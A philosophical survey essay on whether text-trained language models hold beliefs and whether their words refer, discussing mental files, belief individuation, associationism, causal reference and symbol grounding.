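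Robert Brandom later developed a theory on which a sentence's meaning lies in its role in inference. In *Do Large Language Models Advocate for Inferentialism?*, Arai and Tsugawa (2024) explore his theory as a foundation for understanding language models and as an alternative to distributional semantics, which explains a word's meaning by the words that tend to appear near it. Both approaches suit a text-only model because it moves only within language, starting from a text prompt rather than a sight or a sound.

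The most useful theory of the link to things is that of mental files, on which a person keeps something like a file on each object she thinks about and adds to it what she learns from that object. Cappelen and Dever (2021), in *Making AI Intelligible*, stress that the file is about the object it draws on, even if some other object fits its contents better. A woman's file on her neighbour could be wrong in every entry and still be about him. François Recanati, a leading defender of the theory, holds that a file refers to an object through relations that let its owner gain information from it. Seeing the object is the standard example, but hearing or reading about it must also count, since people today can think about Cicero.

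A file can contain information from several objects, so the theory needs a way to determine which one the file refers to. Gareth Evans proposed that a file refers to the dominant source of its information. In his example, a youth nicknamed "Turnip" leaves his village. Many years later a different man settles there, and the old villagers take him for Turnip. At first their file still refers to the youth, but as they gradually add information about the newcomer, it comes to refer to him instead. Evans thought some information counts more than the rest, so the change doesn't simply happen once more than half of the entries come from the newcomer.

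Cappelen and Dever apply Evans's proposal to an imaginary neural network called SmartCredit, which takes in a lot of data about a woman named Lucie and rates her as a high credit risk. Her name may play no real part in the calculation. If SmartCredit's output were about whoever fitted all the data, a few errors in the data could mean it wasn't about Lucie. On Evans's proposal, it is about her as long as she is the dominant source of the data. Cappelen and Dever add that what the system's users care about partly determines which source counts as dominant.

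They also accept the philosopher Aiden Gray's objection that calling a file "labelled" with a name is at best a placeholder for an account of how the two connect. The problem is harder for a text-only model, because it uses the same weights for everything and has no separate record for each object.

### Four links and one belief

These ideas suggest four kinds of link:

- **Activator to word.** Something calls up a word. The sight of the Eiffel Tower calls up "Paris" in a tourist, and a written question can do the same for someone taking a quiz.
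- **Activator to thing.** The activator carries information from the thing. When a tourist sees the Eiffel Tower, the information comes straight from Paris, whereas a newspaper reader gets it from a journalist who was there.
- **Word to thing.** The word stands for something outside language, as "Paris" stands for the city. This is the word-world link.
- **Word to word.** One word calls up another or supports an inference to it, as "capital" leads to "seat of government".

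The table below compares three subjects on the belief that Paris is the capital of France. The resident is sighted and has lived in Paris for years. The distant reader is also sighted, but she has only read about Paris and has never seen a picture of it. The third subject is a text-only model. The numbers are invented to show where the subjects differ, and they run from 0 (no link) to 1 (the strongest possible link).

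| Link (strengths invented) | Sighted resident | Distant reader | Text-only model | How the model has the link |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activator to word: seeing the Eiffel Tower calls up "Paris" | 0.95 | 0.2 | 0 | Not at all |
| Activator to word: seeing a busy street calls up "city" | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0 | Not at all |
| Activator to word: a written question about France's capital calls up "Paris" | 0.95 | 0.9 | 0.95 | Directly |
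| Activator to thing: what calls up the belief carries information from Paris | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.4 | Only through other people's words |
| Word to thing: "Paris" stands for Paris | 0.95 | 0.8 | 0.5 | Only through other people's words, if at all |
| Word to word: "Paris" leads to "capital of France" | 0.95 | 0.9 | 0.95 | Directly |

A name either stands for a city or doesn't, so the two people's numbers in the word-to-thing row represent how well their use of "Paris" would keep up with changes in the city. If someone painted the Eiffel Tower green overnight, the resident would know the next morning, and the reader would know when a newspaper mentioned it. The model would need new training or a prompt that contained the news. The model's 0.5 also reflects a dispute over whether it has the link at all. The answer depends largely on whether a name can keep its reference as it passes from speakers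 to a machine.

The reader and the model are alike in most of the rows that mention Paris. Neither has been there, and both depend on people who have. Yet the reader believes that Paris is the capital of France, so the model's lack of a direct link to Paris isn't enough to show that it doesn't believe this too.

The reader and the model differ in the row for "city". The reader has seen cities and rivers, so when she reads that Paris is a city on a river, she understands the new name through words she learned partly by looking at things. A text-only model learned even those words from text. The grounding argument is therefore stronger if it appeals to the model's lack of direct links to anything at all, rather than to its never having seen Paris. Its defenders still need to say how many direct links a believer needs, since blind people know a good deal about colours.

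### When two beliefs are the same

Suppose that the resident, the reader and the model each have a state that qualifies as a belief about France's capital. Whether they have the same belief depends on individuation, the rule for when two states count as one belief and when as two. The scheme allows three rules, each stricter than the one before it:

- **The things rule.** Two states are the same belief if they concern the same things and represent the same relation between them.
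- **The words rule.** The same words must also express them.
- **The activators rule.** The same activators must also call them up.

Gottlob Frege raised the classic problem for the things rule in the 1890s. The ancient Greeks called a bright body in the evening sky "Hesperus" and one in the morning sky "Phosphorus", and both were the planet Venus. Suppose an astronomer of the time accepts that Hesperus shines in the evening and denies that Phosphorus does. By the things rule, she accepts and denies the same thing about Venus, which makes her look irrational. But she has reasoned well, and she could discover her mistake only by learning more about the sky. The words rule separates what she accepts from what she denies, so it explains why she looks for Hesperus at dusk and Phosphorus at dawn.

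Reports of belief raise the same problem. In Stich's example, David believes that Bart is a spy, and Bart is the president of Yale. On at least one reading, it doesn't follow that David believes the president of Yale is a spy, since he may not know that Bart is the president. Many philosophers recognise a second reading, "de re", on which it does follow, because all that matters is whom David suspects. The things rule fits the de re reading. Stich thinks the distinction is a philosophers' myth with no basis in how people ordinarily talk about belief.

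The words rule has trouble with a case that Saul Kripke published in 1979. Pierre, who grows up in France speaking only French, hears wonderful things about London and says "Londres est jolie" ("London is pretty"). Later he moves to an ugly part of London, picks up English from his neighbours and says "London is not pretty". He never realises that Londres is the city he lives in, and he still thinks that Londres is pretty. By the things rule, he has contradictory beliefs, although he may be an excellent logician. By the words rule, his two beliefs don't conflict, because "Londres" and "London" are different words.

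But if different words always make for different beliefs, someone who speaks only French and someone who speaks only English can't share any belief, not even that Paris is the capital of France. A defender of the words rule could reply that a word and its translation count as the same word. Pierre would then have contradictory beliefs again, since "London" is the translation of "Londres".

Kripke also described a case with only one name. Peter has heard of a pianist called Paderewski and later hears of a Polish statesman called Paderewski. They are the same man, but Peter assumes they are different people because he doubts that politicians have musical talent. He says of the pianist, "Paderewski had musical talent", and of the statesman, "Paderewski had no musical talent". Since both the name and the man are the same, Peter contradicts himself under even the strictest version of the words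 rule.

The activators rule can separate Peter's two beliefs, since talk of concerts calls up one and talk of treaties calls up the other. But it also separates many beliefs that seem to be the same. The resident might think about Paris being the capital when she sees the president's palace, and her blind neighbour when he hears a motorcade go by. By the activators rule, they have different beliefs, and under a rule this strict hardly anyone would agree with anyone else. Even the resident would have a new belief each time something new reminded her of the old one.

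Mental files work better than any of the three rules for the beliefs of a single person. The astronomer has two files on Venus, Pierre has two on London and Peter has two on Paderewski, regardless of the names attached to them. A contradiction within one file is a failure of reason, but a contradiction between two files may only mean that the person lacks information. But we can't use files to decide when two people share a belief, because each person has her own. The things rule seems best for that.

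Hilary Putnam's Twin Earth thought experiment, from 1975, gives a reason to keep things in the rule. Twin Earth is like Earth except that its rivers and taps contain a liquid with a different chemical formula, which Putnam abbreviates as "XYZ". It looks and tastes like water, and the people there call it "water". In 1750, before anyone on either planet knew the chemistry, an Earthling and her twin might both have said "Water quenches thirst". Putnam argued that they meant different things by "water", and Tyler Burge and others extended the argument to beliefs. Under all three rules, the twins' beliefs differ, because the things must be the same and H₂O isn't XYZ.

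A rule based only on words and activators would give the twins the same belief. Some philosophers want such a rule for explaining behaviour, because both twins seem to reach for a glass for the same reason. But a rule without things would omit what makes a belief true or false. The Earthling's belief is true only if H₂O quenches thirst, whether or not XYZ does.

The Twin Earth thought experiment also applies to language models. Suppose engineers on each planet trained a model in the same way, using only text from before 1750. The two bodies of text would match letter for letter, so the models could have identical weights. If each model had beliefs about the liquid in the rivers, their beliefs would still differ. Researchers therefore couldn't work out from the weights alone what a model's beliefs were about. Cappelen and Dever use a different argument to reach a similar conclusion, that the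 inner workings of a machine-learning system don't reveal everything about the content of its classifications.

Under the activators rule, the model and the resident can't share a belief, because sights and sounds call up hers and only text calls up the model's. This is a poor argument against beliefs in models, since most people can't share beliefs with each other under the same rule. Under the words rule, a model that knows English and French could share one belief with a reader who speaks only English and another with a resident who speaks only French, though those two people could share neither belief with each other.

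Under the things rule, the model, the reader and the resident can all share the belief that Paris is the capital of France. The model has this belief only if its state is about Paris and France and represents Paris as the capital of France. According to the grounding argument, the state is about neither Paris nor France. The second requirement raises a separate difficulty, because none of the four links represents a relation.

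### What associations leave out

People can connect two ideas without believing anything about them. Mandelbaum and Millière (2025), in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Associationist Theories of Thought*, use the example of salt and pepper. Someone associates the two if thinking of either brings the other to mind with no further mental step. Similarly, an association between green and toucans makes one thought lead to the other, but it doesn't represent toucans as green.

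Associations also work in both directions in principle, but one direction can be stronger in practice. Someone who always hears "salt and pepper" will think of pepper after salt more easily than salt after pepper. If she associates toucans only with green but green with grass, tea, moss and much else, toucans will make her think of green faster than green makes her think of toucans. Language models show a strong effect of direction when they recall facts, which researchers call the reversal curse. But a link that is stronger in one direction still only makes one thought more likely to follow another, without representing anything as being the case.

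Jong can partly answer this objection, because he identifies belief with associations between objects and attributes rather than between any two ideas. This rules out the association between salt and pepper, since pepper isn't an attribute of salt, but keeps the one between toucans and green. But treating one idea as an attribute of the other already adds something to the bare association. The restriction also fails to exclude some associations that aren't beliefs. Many English speakers readily associate the moon with being made of cheese, but hardly any of them believe it. An account that doesn't require endorsement has trouble explaining why this association isn't a belief.

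Cappelen and Dever suggest that predication depends on function. They draw on the philosopher Peter Hanks, for whom predicating a property of something means sorting it with things that have the property. Hanks gives the example of wasps trained to detect explosives. Trainers lace TNT with sugar, and the wasps learn to fly to anything that smells like TNT. By flying to an object, a wasp sorts it with things that smell like TNT. Cappelen and Dever add that a mental act is an act of predication because its function is to produce judgements that guide action. They think an inner state of an AI system could have this function too, whatever the system's architecture.

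They propose that a link between toucans and green could predicate green of toucans if the link's function were to make the subject treat toucans as green. The link between salt and pepper has no such function. The proposal is promising, but function may not determine exactly what a subject predicates. Cappelen and Dever concede that nothing determines precisely what the wasp judges, since it has no language to express its judgment.

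Even if a link can predicate a property of a thing, associations don't fix who did what to whom. "Dog bites man" and "Man bites dog" contain the same three words, and a set of associations has no order:

{dog, bites, man} = {man, bites, dog}

The two sentences report different events because biting has one place for the biter and another for the bitten:

bites(dog, man) ≠ bites(man, dog)

Remembering the order of the words isn't enough to tell who bit whom, because "It was the man that the dog bit" mentions the man first, though the dog did the biting. The belief that Paris is the capital of France also needs separate places for the capital and the country, because France isn't the capital of Paris.

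Sartori and Orrù (2023) argue in *Language models and psychological sciences* that language models have overcome barriers that once seemed insurmountable for theories based on association. They attribute much of this to attention, the mechanism that controls how much a network uses each earlier word when processing the current one. In their example, "The horse that the boy is chasing is fat", attention links "fat" to "horse" although "boy" is closer. They also gave GPT-4 a puzzle in which someone carries a cup with a ball in it from the kitchen to the bedroom, turns the cup upside down and takes it back to the kitchen. GPT-4 correctly answered that the ball was in the bedroom, while Llama, a much smaller model, answered that it was on the kitchen floor.

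The puzzle mentions both rooms, so associating the ball with a room wouldn't be enough to give the right answer. A model has to track what happened and in what order. One puzzle is very little evidence, and GPT-4's training data could have included similar ones. Still, if attention works as Sartori and Orrù describe, it does more than associate. "Fat" would attach to the boy in "The boy who is chasing the horse is fat", although the sentence mentions the same boy and horse. A link that changes with the grammar of each sentence is very different from the link between salt and pepper, which depends on how often the two have occurred together.

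Negation is even harder to represent with associations. A learner that only counted which words occur together would link "Sydney", "capital" and "Australia" more strongly each time it read "Sydney is not the capital of Australia". A missing link isn't a denial either. Most people have never connected Lima with being the capital of Mongolia, but they haven't considered the idea and rejected it.

An associationist might handle simple denials with negative links, so that "capital of Australia" suppresses "Sydney" instead of calling it up. But someone can believe "Either Sydney or Canberra is the capital" or "If parliament moves, Sydney will be the capital" without having made up her mind about Sydney, so neither a positive nor a negative link would be right.

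People also reason in ways that depend on the form of their beliefs. Stich gives the example of Maggie, who believes that all Italians love pasta. If she comes to believe that everyone at Sven's party is Italian, she will probably conclude that everyone at the party loves pasta. She could reason the same way about any other nationality and food, so her inference depends on the form of her beliefs. In *Against dispositionalism*, Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum (2017) defend the view that beliefs are relations to structured mental representations. They write in *Non-Inferential Transitions* that unconscious logical inference seems to rely on the syntactic structure of such representations, and that associative transitions are harder to explain in this way.

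The scheme of links therefore needs additional structure. It needs places in a relation, with a particular thing in each place. It needs something that works like "not", "if", "or" and "all". It also needs the difference between relying on a proposition and merely supposing it. With that structure, someone who knows the capitals of France and Australia relies on propositions such as

capital(Paris, France)

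not capital(Sydney, Australia)

A system could acquire this structure through associative learning. Mandelbaum and Millière imagine a child whose father makes dinner every time he comes home. She might just associate his being home with dinner, but she might also learn the proposition that if he is home, dinner will come soon. In *The New Associationism*, Rothschild (2026) argues that modern AI supports a modest associationism about learning, because systems from language models to game-playing programs learn through a uniform, gradual process of correcting errors. This claim about how systems learn leaves open whether they end up with associations or something more structured.

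So a language model that learned by predicting words could still contain something equivalent to capital(Paris, France) and rely on it. But if nothing linked its word "Paris" to the city, that state would not be the belief the resident has.

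## How a text-trained model's words could refer to things

When a model answers "Paris", the word may refer to the city, or it may be a mark that only readers connect with the city. Whether the word refers to the city is a separate question from what the model's internal states are about, and from whether the model refers to Paris the way a speaker with the city in mind does. The word "Paris" on a road sign refers to the city even when nobody is looking at the sign.

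### How a name reaches its bearer

Many philosophers used to think that a name refers to whatever fits the descriptions its users associate with it. John Searle thought "Aristotle" referred to whoever fitted enough of a cluster of descriptions that included "the teacher of Alexander" and "the most famous philosopher from Stagira". Saul Kripke argued that people can use a name to refer to someone even if their descriptions of him are wrong or too vague to single him out. *Does ChatGPT refer with Names?*, an essay on the website nonsite.org, recounts two of his examples. Someone whose only belief about Einstein is that he invented the atomic bomb is wrong, but still refers to Einstein when using his name. Someone who knows only that Cicero was a Roman orator still refers to Cicero, although Rome had many orators.

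Kripke proposed that a name reaches its bearer through its history:

1. Someone introduces the name for a thing, often one she can see or point to. Kripke called this a "baptism".
2. Other people pick up the name from her and pass it on.
3. A speaker much later in the chain uses the name. It refers to the thing at the start, even if he knows almost nothing about that thing.

A chain of past uses leading back to a thing isn't enough to make a name refer to it. "Santa Claus" goes back to a real saint but now refers to a fictional character. In *Large language models and linguistic intentionality*, Grindrod (2024) gives the example of a man who names his dog after Fidel Castro. The man's use of "Castro" traces back to the Cuban leader but refers to the dog. To handle such cases, Kripke required each speaker to intend to refer to the same thing as earlier speakers did. Much of the dispute about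 language models concerns this intention.

### The argument from training text

Mandelkern and Linzen (2024), in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, apply the causal account to models by adapting a contrast from Hilary Putnam. In their version, ants crawling through the sand at a picnic happen to leave a trail that looks like the sentence "Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete", and a logic student called Luke sends the same sentence as a text message. Luke has said something false about Giuseppe Peano, since Kurt Gödel proved the theorem, but the ants haven't said anything.

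Luke's "Peano" refers to Peano because he got the name from people whose use of it goes back to Peano. His knowledge of Peano can't explain the difference, because his only substantive belief about Peano fits Gödel, and he learned the name from a one-sentence article that made the same mistake. Putnam added that speakers can rely on experts, so someone who can't tell an elm from a beech still says something false if she points at an elm and calls it a beech.

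A sceptic may say that a model receives only strings of symbols, and that nothing in the shape of a string determines what it refers to. Mandelkern and Linzen accept the second point but reply that the strings have histories. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. A word refers to a thing if its use traces back to that thing through the right kind of causal chain in a speech community.
2. The words in a model's training text have such histories, whether or not the model can find them out.
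3. The model's own use of the words continues those chains.

So the model's words refer to things.

They defend the first two premises and treat the third as the open question. They argue for it by saying that chatbots such as ChatGPT use language with people in ordinary ways, which suggests that the chatbots belong to the speech community. This is weak support, because on their own account Luke differs from the ants in the history behind his words, however ordinary the ants' sentence looks. A better reason is that the model writes "Peano" because people used that name for Peano. If they had always called him something else, the model would write that instead.

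They also describe Izzy, an imaginary man who has spent his life in a sensory deprivation chamber. His only contact with the world is a screen that displays text and sends the messages he forms in his mind. He gradually learns to use it, and one day he writes "Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete". Most people would presumably say that Izzy has referred to Peano. If so, someone's words can refer to things they have had no perceptual contact with. But Izzy is a human with intentions, so his case doesn't show that a model without intentions could do the same.

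### Words that have no object to trace back to

Baggio and Murphy, in *On the referential capacity of language models*, initially grant the argument for names such as "Peano" and terms for natural kinds such as "water", but object that it covers little else. The histories of words like "democracy", "love" and "mathematics" don't begin with an object someone could have pointed to. In their view, such words go back to concepts that organise what people know, feel and do. Words like "here", "now" and "us" raise a different problem, because what they refer to depends on who is speaking, where and when. It is hard to say what place a model's "here" could refer to.

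The objection matters even for a simple sentence about France. "Paris" and "France" are names, but "capital" is more like "democracy" than "water", since a city is a capital only because of what people do and accept. A defender of the causal account could extend Putnam's point about experts. People who don't know exactly what makes a city a capital still use the word to refer to the status that lawyers and officials have in mind, and perhaps a model's "capital" gets its reference in the same way. This argument would need a theory of how words for social arrangements refer, which Mandelkern and Linzen don't offer.

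Baggio and Murphy also ask about a model trained only on photographs of ant trails that accidentally spelled English sentences. They consider it obvious that its output would have no philosophical importance, however fluent and accurate. But a causal theorist can agree that this model's words wouldn't refer. Her theory predicts this because the accidental sentences, unlike encyclopedia articles, have no history of use.

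They disagree most deeply with the idea that words refer at all. Like the philosopher P. F. Strawson, they think that people, rather than words, refer to things. They see a word as more like an instruction to the mind of someone who understands it, and they think a model lacks the mental systems to carry it out. But they still want a model's text to be open to criticism. If "Peano" in a model's biography of Peano had no connection with him, people could call the sentence "Peano taught in Bologna" false only under a reader's interpretation. They suggest saying that the text is about whatever it would be about if a person had written it. A model's summary of research on electrons would then be about electrons, even though neither the model nor its words referred to them.

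### The two senses of "bat"

In *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025) go further than Baggio and Murphy. Their argument has two premises:

1. A model's outputs have literal meanings only if the model has intentions of certain kinds.
2. Language models can't have intentions of those kinds.

So a model's outputs are meaningless.

Hattiangadi and Schoubye support the first premise with ambiguous words. In their example, Sita sees something stuck in a window, takes it for a flying mammal and says "A bat is stuck in the window". It is actually a piece of sports equipment. Everyone else can see this, so they assume she means the equipment. Hattiangadi and Schoubye think most people would still judge what she said to be false. If they are right, her intention made "bat" mean the mammal, even though her listeners had good reason to think she meant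 the equipment. They then extend the point to all words. Any sound could mean anything, so a speaker must have some grasp, which needn't be conscious, of the conventions she is following.

Mandelkern and Linzen consider a similar case, in which a model writes "Kim won't eat the kiwi" and the kiwi could be a fruit or a bird. They reply that nearby sentences usually show which it is. Sita's case is a problem for this reply because the context favoured one meaning and she expressed the other. Their second reply is better. In BERT, an early language model from Google, researchers found that the internal vectors for an ambiguous word form separate clusters for its different senses.

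Hattiangadi and Schoubye say that a model encodes "bat" in the same vector whichever sense is meant, but that is true only before the network's layers revise the vector to fit its context. On their account, Sita means the mammal because her concept of that animal led her to speak, and an unspoken intention is that kind of connection between an internal representation and behaviour. A model that wrote "bat" because of the state it uses for the mammal would have a similar connection. They could still deny that this state represents an animal, but their argument would then no longer depend on the ambiguity of "bat".

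They give another argument for the second premise. When Sita is asked how to get from Jackson Heights to New York University, she remembers that the F train runs to West 4th Street and that the university is near there. They say a model has no memories of these places and only calculates which token is likely to come next. This argument comes close to the redescription fallacy, since the calculation might itself use stored information about New York.

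Hattiangadi and Schoubye argue that deferring to other people's use of a word also takes an intention. They are answering the suggestion that if Luke can refer to Peano by relying on other people, a model might do the same without any intention of its own. In their version, Lucy learns the name "Peano" from an unreliable website and uses it to refer to the mathematician. If she later gave the name to her pet aardvark, it would have the same history, but she would be using it to refer to the aardvark. They add that a general intention to speak as others do wouldn't settle which kind of bat she meant.

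Mandelkern and Linzen partly agree. They reject the idea that a speaker must intend to refer to whoever fits her beliefs, since Luke would then refer to Gödel. But they allow that she may need a weaker intention, to use a word as her community does. A child can have this intention without being able to explain reference. They leave open whether models have it and warn against demanding more of models than of children.

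The aardvark example shows that a new intention can break a chain, but not that every link needs its own intention. Perhaps people continue the existing use by default and refer to something else only if they decide to. If so, a model that had made no such decision would also continue the existing use.

Grindrod develops this possibility using a later theory by Gareth Evans. Evans held that a community keeps a shared body of information about the bearer of each name. "Producers" of the name can deal with the bearer directly and add to this information. "Consumers" only draw on it, as everyone alive today does with "Aristotle", but they still count as full users of the name. Grindrod argues that language models are consumers. They can give and rephrase information about Aristotle, and they can identify Barbara as a person, the UK as a place and the NHS as an organisation in the sentence "Barbara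 came to the UK to work in the NHS".

Evans thought that a consumer must intend to take part in the practice of using a particular name, chiefly because several people can share one. Grindrod drops this requirement and suggests that other facts, such as how the conversation goes on, could settle which bearer is meant. His version concedes to the sceptic that a community made up only of models couldn't keep its names referring to things. It also assumes that someone else has already introduced the name.

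### Intentions that belong to someone else

Even Hattiangadi and Schoubye accept that a photocopy of Rachel Carson's *Silent Spring* has meaning. The photocopier has no intentions, but Carson did, and the copy preserves what she wrote. A word can therefore refer derivatively, through the intentions of someone other than its producer. A language model's words could refer in this way through the intentions of its designers or of the people who wrote its training text.

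*Does ChatGPT refer with Names?* argues that the names ChatGPT produces refer to things because its designers built it to produce true and relevant sentences. A thermostat whose display reads "The temperature is 70.3 F" similarly displays a truth because its makers built it to do so. If a father and son are both called Samuel and share an e-mail account, an automatic e-mail from their bank that begins "Message for SAMUEL" is for one of them in particular, even though nobody at the bank was thinking of either.

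The essay rejects the philosopher Steffen Koch's argument that a model continues the chains of use in its training text. Koch holds that people do this through an intention, and that a model's design serves the same purpose by making it use words as they are used in the texts. The essay argues that training treats text only as data about sequences of words, just as someone can count how often "and" occurs in philosophy books while ignoring what the philosophers meant.

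The comparison is doubtful because a count of "and" preserves almost nothing of the books, whereas the essay says that a trained model has an implicit semantics. The essay also cites ChatGPT's own description of how it works, which is poor evidence because the model may just be repeating what people have written about such systems. Finally, the essay suggests that ChatGPT treats names roughly as Searle thought people did, taking them to stand for whatever fits a cluster of descriptions. If names worked only in this way, a model that had read only Luke's mistaken article would use "Peano" to refer to Gödel.

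*Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?* raises another difficulty for this proposal. Suppose two teams build the same model, one as a chatbot and the other to measure how probable sentences are. If reference depends on the designers' intentions, only the chatbot's words refer, even when both models produce the same text from the same prompt. Lederman and Mahowald find this hard to believe.

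### Copied words and coined names

"Bibliotechnism" is Lederman and Mahowald's name for the view that a language model is a cultural technology like a printing press, with no beliefs, desires or intentions. They develop the view from the psychologist Alison Gopnik's work. On this view, if a model's words mean anything, they must inherit their meaning from people's words.

This works easily for exact copies. If the wind blows a page from a biography of Shakespeare into a faulty photocopier, the word "Shakespeare" on the copy still refers to him. New sentences are harder, and Lederman and Mahowald approach them by considering programs simpler than language models. One program picks single words at random from human writing. Each word refers as a photocopied word does, but if the program produced "Shakespeare was born in 1564", the sentence as a whole would be meaningless, because only luck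 put the words in that order. Another program replaces the names in a human-written sentence with other names. If a person had written "Shakespeare was born in 1564", the program might turn it into "Plato was born in 1564", which is new and false but still meaningful, because the program reliably preserves the grammar of the original.

A language model does something similar on a larger scale. It produces sentences that people can understand because it learned from such sentences. If it had learned from gibberish, it would produce gibberish. This is why Lederman and Mahowald hold that new text can inherit its meaning from old text.

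This also helps answer Baggio and Murphy's objection that a model's tokens often aren't words. One of OpenAI's tokenisers, for example, splits "motionlessness" into "motion" and "lessness". But a photocopier responds to light and dark patches on paper rather than to words, and the words on its copies still have their meanings.

Hattiangadi and Schoubye object that a model isn't sensitive to whether its training text can be understood. They imagine people whose language has the same grammar as English but gives the words wildly different meanings. If the statistics of their writing matched those of English, a model trained on it would have the same weights and produce the same output. Yet a photocopier in that community would also produce the same marks as one in ours, and its copies would mean what the originals meant there. The example shows that a model can't distinguish the two languages,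 but not that its words inherit no meaning from either.

Coined names are harder for bibliotechnism to explain. Lederman and Mahowald asked GPT-4 to choose a historical person, invent an unrelated name for that person and give true facts under the new name. It wrote that "Marion Starlight" was born in the 18th century, played a critical role in the French Revolution, was involved in the Committee of Public Safety and was executed during the Thermidorian Reaction. Lederman and Mahowald take the name to refer to Maximilien Robespierre. Nobody in the training text used "Marion Starlight" for him, so the model had no use of the name to copy.

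A bibliotechnist could reply that "Marion Starlight" stands in for "Robespierre", a name that the training text contains many times. But Lederman and Mahowald give a second example, in which a model draws a new picture out of keyboard characters, names its parts and uses those names to describe it. They infer from earlier work on code-generated pictures that models can do this. The parts of the picture didn't exist until the model drew them, so no person had referred to them by any name.

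If the names refer derivatively, someone's intentions must lie behind them, and Lederman and Mahowald consider four groups of people besides the writers of the training text:

- **The people who rate a model's answers during training.** Models without this training could probably coin names too.
- **The designers.** The two teams with the same model are again a problem.
- **The person who writes the prompt.** A random process might produce the same prompt by chance, and the coined name would still seem to refer.
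- **The reader.** This is the option they find most promising. Cappelen and Dever propose that a machine's words mean whatever would give the reader the most knowledge. But a frog might evolve to make a croak that sounds like "rain" only on nights before rain. People could learn about the weather from the croak, yet it wouldn't be an English word.

On a standard theory, introducing a name requires intending to use it for a particular thing. If models have beliefs, desires and intentions, this theory explains how they can coin names, just as it does for people. Lederman and Mahowald therefore conclude that the names models coin are "some evidence" that models have these attitudes, at least as interpretationists understand them. They don't infer that models are conscious.

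The evidence depends on the judgement that the names refer, and the authors have some sympathy with the bibliotechnist who denies it. "Marion Starlight" is an uncertain example because much of the description also fits Louis de Saint-Just, who sat on the same committee as Robespierre and was guillotined on the same day. If GPT-4 had selected Robespierre before it wrote the description, that could make the name refer to him. If it only produced one plausible detail after another, it is unclear why the name should refer to him and not to Saint-Just.

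The picture avoids this problem because a label can sit next to the part it names. But coining a name may not require an intention. A digital camera gives each new photograph a name such as "IMG_2041", and that name refers to the photograph even though the camera has no beliefs about it and no person has named it or perhaps even looked at it. The camera's designers intended its names to work this way, however, so the case for attitudes in models depends heavily on the example of the two teams.

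### Reference without belief

Even if the causal account is right and a model's "Paris" refers to Paris, the model might have no beliefs about Paris, because people can utter a word that refers to something without believing anything about it. Suppose a wedding guest who knows no Finnish reads out "Turku on kaunis" ("Turku is beautiful") from a relative's phonetic spelling. His word "Turku" refers to the city, and the Finnish guests hear a claim about it, but he has no beliefs about Turku and doesn't even know that it is a place.

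Some theories of language make it even easier for words to refer when the speaker has no beliefs. Grindrod also discusses Ruth Millikan, who explains a word's meaning by its lineage. People keep reproducing a word because it does something useful for speakers and hearers, and a particular use of it has meaning if it belongs to that line of reproduction, whether or not any mental state accompanies it. Grindrod thinks that a model's words may qualify, because training makes the model sensitive to the reasons people use a word where they do. But the less a theory requires of a speaker, the less we can infer from the fact that a model's words refer. On Millikan's theory, a model with no beliefs could write meaningful sentences about Paris.

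The causal account therefore answers only part of the grounding argument. It shows how words can refer to things that the speaker has never perceived or acted on, but that argument concerns the state that produces the words. A model could write "Paris", and the word could refer to the city, even if the state that produced it was only about words.

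## Whether a model's internal states are about things or only about text

A model that believes Paris is the capital of France must have an internal state about Paris, not just about the word "Paris". Two thought experiments have led many people to doubt that training on text could produce such a state.

### The dictionary and the octopus

In Harnad's thought experiment, someone who knows no language tries to learn Chinese from a Chinese-Chinese dictionary. The learner might find out which strings of characters go together, but would never find out that one of them stands for horses. Harnad was arguing against the symbolic AI of the time, programs that manipulated symbols by explicit rules. He wanted to show that the symbols in such a program have only the meaning that people give them when they read the output. The symbol grounding problem is the question of how symbols could get a meaning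 of their own.

Harnad proposed solving the problem by combining a symbolic program with a neural network that would connect the program's symbols to sensory input (Coelho Mollo and Millière 2023, *The Vector Grounding Problem*). A text-only model is a neural network without such input, and at first sight its rows of numbers are connected only to other numbers.

Bender and Koller devised a thought experiment about language models. Two English speakers on separate desert islands send each other messages through an underwater cable. A very intelligent octopus taps the cable. It knows no English and has never seen anything on the islands, but it learns which signals tend to follow which. It then cuts the cable and answers the messages itself. Bender and Koller meant to show that a learner with only the form of language can't learn its meaning, which they define as a relation between expressions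 and what speakers intend to communicate with them.

They also thought the octopus would eventually be exposed, for example when a castaway asked how to build a coconut catapult. Language models often answer such questions plausibly, which counts against that prediction. Coelho Mollo and Millière therefore consider an octopus that the castaways never detect. Its messages still seem to mean nothing to it, so the thought experiment now depends only on that intuition.

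The signals that the octopus records depend on what happens on the islands. The castaways write "coconut" because there are coconuts on the beach, and they probably complain about rain more often in wet weather. Anyone who thinks the octopus's states can't be about coconuts has to explain why this indirect dependence isn't enough.

### Five kinds of grounding

Coelho Mollo and Millière think the debate has suffered because people use "grounding" for five different things:

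- **Referential grounding** connects a representation to what it stands for, such as a thought about Paris to the city.
- **Sensorimotor grounding** connects a concept to representations from the senses and from movement. Someone's concept of football might draw on the look of a pitch and the feel of kicking a ball.
- **Relational grounding** connects words to other words, as "bachelor" goes with "unmarried" and "male".
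- **Communicative grounding** is what people do in conversation when they make sure they have understood each other.
- **Epistemic grounding** connects words to a store of information. MYCIN, a medical program from the 1970s, searched a set of rules and facts about blood infections before it suggested a diagnosis.

"The Vector Grounding Problem" argues that referential grounding is the basic kind, because the other four don't explain how any state comes to be about something in the world. Sensorimotor grounding links a concept to another representation in the same system, such as a mental image of a pitch, but the link doesn't explain what makes that image an image of a pitch. If the image is of a pitch because it looks like one, the explanation is the resemblance, not the link. Relational grounding leaves the learner with words defined only by other words, as in Harnad's dictionary. Communicative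 grounding, in which two people check that they mean the same thing by "Paris", requires each of them to mean something by it already. Epistemic grounding in a store of medical facts helps only if its entries are about diseases.

This reasoning doesn't show that a system without senses can have referential grounding, because sensory contact may be the only way to get it. To rule that out, Coelho Mollo and Millière need an account of what referential grounding requires.

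### Information and selection

They draw their account from mainstream theories of how animals represent things. In a later summary, Coelho Mollo and Millière state two conditions for an internal state to be about something:

1. The state carries information about the thing, through a causal chain that may be long and indirect.
2. Evolution, learning or training selected the state because carrying that information helped the system.

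Tree rings meet only the first condition. They carry information about a tree's age, but the usefulness of that information to trees is not why rings developed. A frog's fly detector meets both conditions. It fires when a fly crosses the frog's field of view, and frogs whose detectors tracked flies ate better and left more offspring. The second condition also explains how a state can be wrong. When a frog snaps at a pellet, its detector misrepresents the pellet as prey, because selection favoured the detector for indicating prey.

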